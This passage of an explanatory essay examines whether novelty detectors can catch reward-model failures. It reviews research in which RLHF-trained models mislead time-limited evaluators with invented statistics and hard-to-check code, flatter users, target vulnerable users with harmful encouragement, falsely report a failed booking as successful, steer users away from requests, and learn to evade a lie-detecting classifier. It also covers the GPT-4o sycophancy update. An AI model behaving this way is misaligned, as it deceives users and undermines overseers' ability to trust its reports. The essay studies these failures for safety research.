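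A high AUROC also does not determine where to set the threshold. The reference set contains easy questions, so the activity on hard questions may look unusual even when the answers are correct. AUROC does not measure this problem, because the test compares hard questions only with each other. Mallen and colleagues note that the problem could make it difficult to choose a threshold. A threshold based on the easy questions might flag nearly every hard one.

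These experiments come closer to subtle falsehood than the tests of the other methods, because the wording of the answers doesn't show which ones are wrong. However, a quirky model uses one process for correct answers and a different one for wrong answers. A chatbot that learned from a mistaken web page that arthritis patients should take methotrexate daily would recall the dose in the same way as any other fact, so there would be no unusual processing to detect.

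### Features that people can name

Activations are hard to interpret because each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. People can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to dosing schedules and another to rhyme.

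Johnston and colleagues included such features in their tests on Llama 3.1 8B. One detector counted the features that were active on a test question but had never been active in the reference set. Its average AUROC was 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary activations. Across tasks and layers, the two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.99. Both did very well on arithmetic but no better than guessing on reviews and city populations.

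Splitting the activations into features therefore made no difference by itself. The detector counted every new feature equally, including any that had nothing to do with Bob's mistakes. The autoencoders may also have lacked features for some of the mistakes, because they learned their features from the Llama model before the researchers trained it to imitate Bob.

The possible advantage is that a person could choose which features to count. A pharmacist could count those for drugs, diseases and dosing intervals, and ignore those for rhyme. The 2025 study did not try this. It would work only if the dictionary distinguished "weekly" from "daily", which is not guaranteed because the autoencoder is trained to reproduce activations accurately overall and can leave out a distinction that is rare in its training texts. The chosen features would also have to suit the kind of error. In image experiments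 by Li and colleagues, directions useful for detecting one kind of novelty worsened detection of another.

### Who chooses the features

Depending on the method, different people choose the relevant features, or a training process that nobody directly controls determines them. The table shows what can happen to the wrong methotrexate dose if the chosen features omit the dosing interval.

| Detector | What counts as familiar | What determines the relevant features | Wrong dose if the interval is left out |
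|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Answers from the model before reinforcement learning | Raters' choices, and the pairs they saw | Has the same summary as the correct dose |
| Caution | The language model's own answers | The reward model's training, and what a small network cannot predict | Adds nothing to the prediction error |
| Generated examples | A collection of ordinary texts | The developer who describes the unwanted answers | Caught only if it resembles a listed error |
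| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Verified answers to easy questions | The detector's designer, who may use all the activity or train probes for truth | Caught only if something else about the processing is unusual |
| Sparse autoencoder | Verified answers to easy questions | The autoencoder's training, and anyone who selects from its features | Activates no new feature |

Relying on preferences partly hides the developer's choice of what to keep, without removing it. Raters can show that they care about a property only if they are given pairs that differ in it, so the people who assemble the pairs help to decide what InfoRM keeps, perhaps without realising it. Caution also depends on such pairs, but indirectly, because its features come from a reward model trained on them.

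An explicit list is just as likely to be incomplete, but other people can check it. If a developer asks for answers with wrong dosing intervals, a pharmacist can read the request and notice that it omits wrong tablet counts and dangerous drug combinations. InfoRM provides no list of the properties it has discarded, so a developer would have to think of a distinction, such as "weekly" versus "daily", and test whether InfoRM still makes it.

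The methods can also be combined. A language model could copy rated answers about medicines, changing only the dosing interval, and raters could then compare each copy with its original. The interval would help predict the raters' choices, so InfoRM's training would favor encoding it. In ensembles trained on the same pairs, the models' predictions of its effect would also vary less. Both effects depend on raters noticing which interval is wrong.

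## Studies of raters and of a deployed model

Only one of the three reasons for an unwarranted score, a lack of relevant judgements, makes an answer new to the reward model. Raters seem instead to have approved many of the highly rated harmful answers by mistake or because they could not see the faults.

### Errors stated with confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some answers assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

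| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of these three styles, the assertive one had the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in it. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew their own hypothesis, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap is large. The researchers found errors in assertive answers at 11 times the rate crowdworkers reported, compared with less than twice the rate for cautious answers.

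Other raters scored the answers' overall quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested have a similar bias, since they gave lower scores to correct answers that expressed doubt.

The crowdworkers could have looked up the facts, so these are mostly mistaken approvals, which a novelty detector has no reason to flag.

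### Wrong answers that survive checking

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes errors harder to spot. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but few people could read it all in that time. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

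For the questions, the team used two reward models. One was trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
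|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to a change in which problems it failed.

After training, the model's invented statistics were more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers more consistent. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

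The evaluators could not detect these errors in the time they had. People without a time limit had determined the correct answers, so whether a rater can detect an error depends on the rater's time and tools. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled evaluators far less often.

A novelty detector might have flagged the wrong programs because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated structure than before. The team did not test one, and it would also have flagged correct programs written in the same style. They did test a probe on the model's activations, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on cue. The "quirky" models discussed earlier also made mistakes on cue, so detectors that work on them may fail on errors that arise from ordinary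 training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) extends the result to answers that mislead without necessarily being false. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) also became more common on one of the paper's benchmarks. An answer that truthfully praises a product but omits its main defect may contain only claims that raters have already approved, so a detector would have to notice the omission.

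### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for one of its causes in 15,000 answer pairs from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted raters' choices from those comparisons. No feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

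The team then wrote prompts in which users stated 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because the team had selected each from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

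Later studies found a less uniform bias. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model graded how much each answer supported the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

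| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' preference for agreement was weak overall, and much of it was appropriate. It also depended on who was rating and why. Chatbot Arena's voters choose between answers as users of the site, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

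These figures cover two problems that look identical in a chatbot's answers. Suppose a patient with arthritis writes, "I take methotrexate every day, which I think is right", and the chatbot agrees with this mistake. If raters have often approved when a chatbot agreed with mistaken users, as Chatbot Arena's voters did on moral questions, the rated answers already include this kind of flattery, wrongly labeled as good. Neither distance from the rated answers nor disagreement among reward models would reveal it, and an information bottleneck would keep agreement as a useful feature.

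Suppose instead that the raters saw agreement only with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model could still learn to reward agreement in general. If it did, its high score for agreeing with the mistaken patient would be unsupported, and the answer would have semantic novelty even though the wording, "Yes, that's right", is very familiar. To flag the answer, a detector would have to represent whether the patient's claim is true.

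### How training spreads an approved mistake

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when optimisation increases sycophancy. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers agree with the mistaken patient and score 1.0, while the rest correct the patient and score 0. With β = 1, the share that agrees becomes

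0.1 × e / (0.1 × e + 0.9) = 23%

With β = 3, the share of agreeing answers becomes 69%. If corrections scored 1.0 and agreeing answers 0, β = 1 would reduce the share to 4%. Rewards that favoured agreement over correction were common in the team's experiments.

The model could have given any of the agreeing answers in this example before training. The change is visible only across many answers, as with the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

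However, most sycophancy may start before a model is trained on preference data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

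The three models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so optimisation against a reward model might have a larger effect. The result is also a problem for InfoRM's detector, because if a model already flatters users before reinforcement learning, the reference set includes flattery.

### Tactics learned from users

A model usually has little information about paid raters, but users reveal a lot about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users in therapy-like conversations wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this support, the model learned to identify them from their background information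 and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

In another setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The team then had another language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The model stopped lying but began steering users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

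The encouragement of drug use is a mistaken approval, and the false confirmation is an error that users could not perceive. The remark about the weather is different when it first appears, because it manipulates the user into dropping a request. If no rater has seen this tactic before, the remark is semantically new, even if its wording is ordinary. A detector could flag it if the detector's features distinguished honest advice about a trip from an attempt to hide a failure.

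The tactic may be detectable as new only briefly, because Williams and colleagues' method collects new feedback after every round of training and the tactic soon has approving ratings. A detector that adds each round's rated answers to its reference set would then count the tactic as familiar. A detector with a fixed reference set of checked answers would avoid this, but it would also keep flagging legitimate new answers.

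When a model targets vulnerable users, reviewers also have to check many false flags. If 2% of a service's answers manipulate these users, a detector that catches all of them but also flags 5% of the other answers is wrong in 71% of its flags.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, but later studies suggest that real users also reward some harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations that could disempower users, for example by weakening their control over their beliefs or decisions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better answers.

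*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared participants who used a sycophantic model with participants who used a less sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to return to it. They were also less willing to repair a conflict with another person. That harm occurs outside the conversation and may come later, so a rater who sees only the answer cannot observe it.

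### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

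OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update introduced one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

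The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

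Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception, hallucination and personality block a release even when the metrics looked good. It planned to add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it also promised more attention to long-term satisfaction and more ways to personalise ChatGPT. Personalisation can increase inappropriate agreement, depending on its form. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised such agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models.

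### What a novelty detector could have seen

OpenAI's accounts do not mention a novelty detector, so its likely performance can only be inferred. A hypothetical example shows how the update could have made the model more flattering without any unfamiliar answer. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.2 and 1.0. The primary signal alone favours the candid answer, but if both signals have equal weight, the candid answer scores 0.6 and the flattering one 0.7. Only the weights have changed, not the answers or the ratings behind each signal.

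A detector that compared single answers with rated ones would probably have failed to flag most of the flattery, because users had approved of similar answers. The A/B tests had the same weakness because they relied on the same kind of judgement from more users. When users rated an answer, they could not perceive harm that developed after the conversation, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. Some of the impulsive actions that the model urged may have been unlike anything raters had judged, but OpenAI has not published the data needed to check this.

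Comparing thousands of answers from the old and new versions would have had a better chance of revealing the problem. The expert testers noticed a change in tone, and a detector might have measured it. But OpenAI had intended to change the model's default personality, so evidence of a change would not have shown that it was harmful. Measuring how often the model endorsed users' false claims would have been more informative, but that is a sycophancy evaluation, and a developer who knew to run one would not need a novelty detector.

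### Rating the answers again

A defender of novelty detection could reply that an answer should count as familiar only if someone competent has judged it. A developer could discard the crowdworkers' ratings and keep only the experts'. Flattery that only crowdworkers had approved would then be unsupported, an ordinary gap in the data that a detector could flag for an expert. Tools that expose hidden errors could likewise turn differences that raters could not perceive into ordinary gaps.

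The reply is right that better raters would change many labels. Hosking and colleagues found nearly five times as many factual errors in ordinary answers as their crowdworkers did. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers' ratings of empathy with trained experts' ratings. The median agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the crowdworkers were systematically too generous.

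However, at five minutes each, having experts re-rate the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference would take about 3,400 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. If experts re-rated only 2,000 of them, the trusted reference set would shrink by 95%, and the detector would flag many more acceptable answers. Novelty in the original data cannot guide the choice of those 2,000, because the bad labels belong to familiar answers. Random checks could find the bad labels, as could the audit that Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend, which compares ratings by the type of claim and whether it is valid.

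Assistance can also be unreliable. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) uses a classifier that reads a model's activations to help label preference data. The classifier caught about 35% of deceptive answers with no false alarms, and 99.8% when it also flagged 25% of honest answers. It generalised well to unfamiliar cases, but certain wordings could fool it, and training on its labels may teach a model to evade it. Similarly, the filter that Williams and colleagues used replaced an obvious lie with a subtler tactic.

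Raters can close some gaps only with evidence from outside the answer, such as a hospital record showing that a tablet count was invented. The effect of advice on a friendship may take months to appear, and no tool can show it to raters when they judge the answer.

When re-rating works, it corrects the reward model directly. Once experts have marked daily methotrexate for arthritis as wrong and the developer has retrained the reward model, an answer recommending it should score poorly whether or not a detector flags it. The detector is still useful for directing experts to claims that nobody competent has judged, if the developer acts on what the experts report. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that something was wrong with a model update, but the company gave more weight to the users who liked it.
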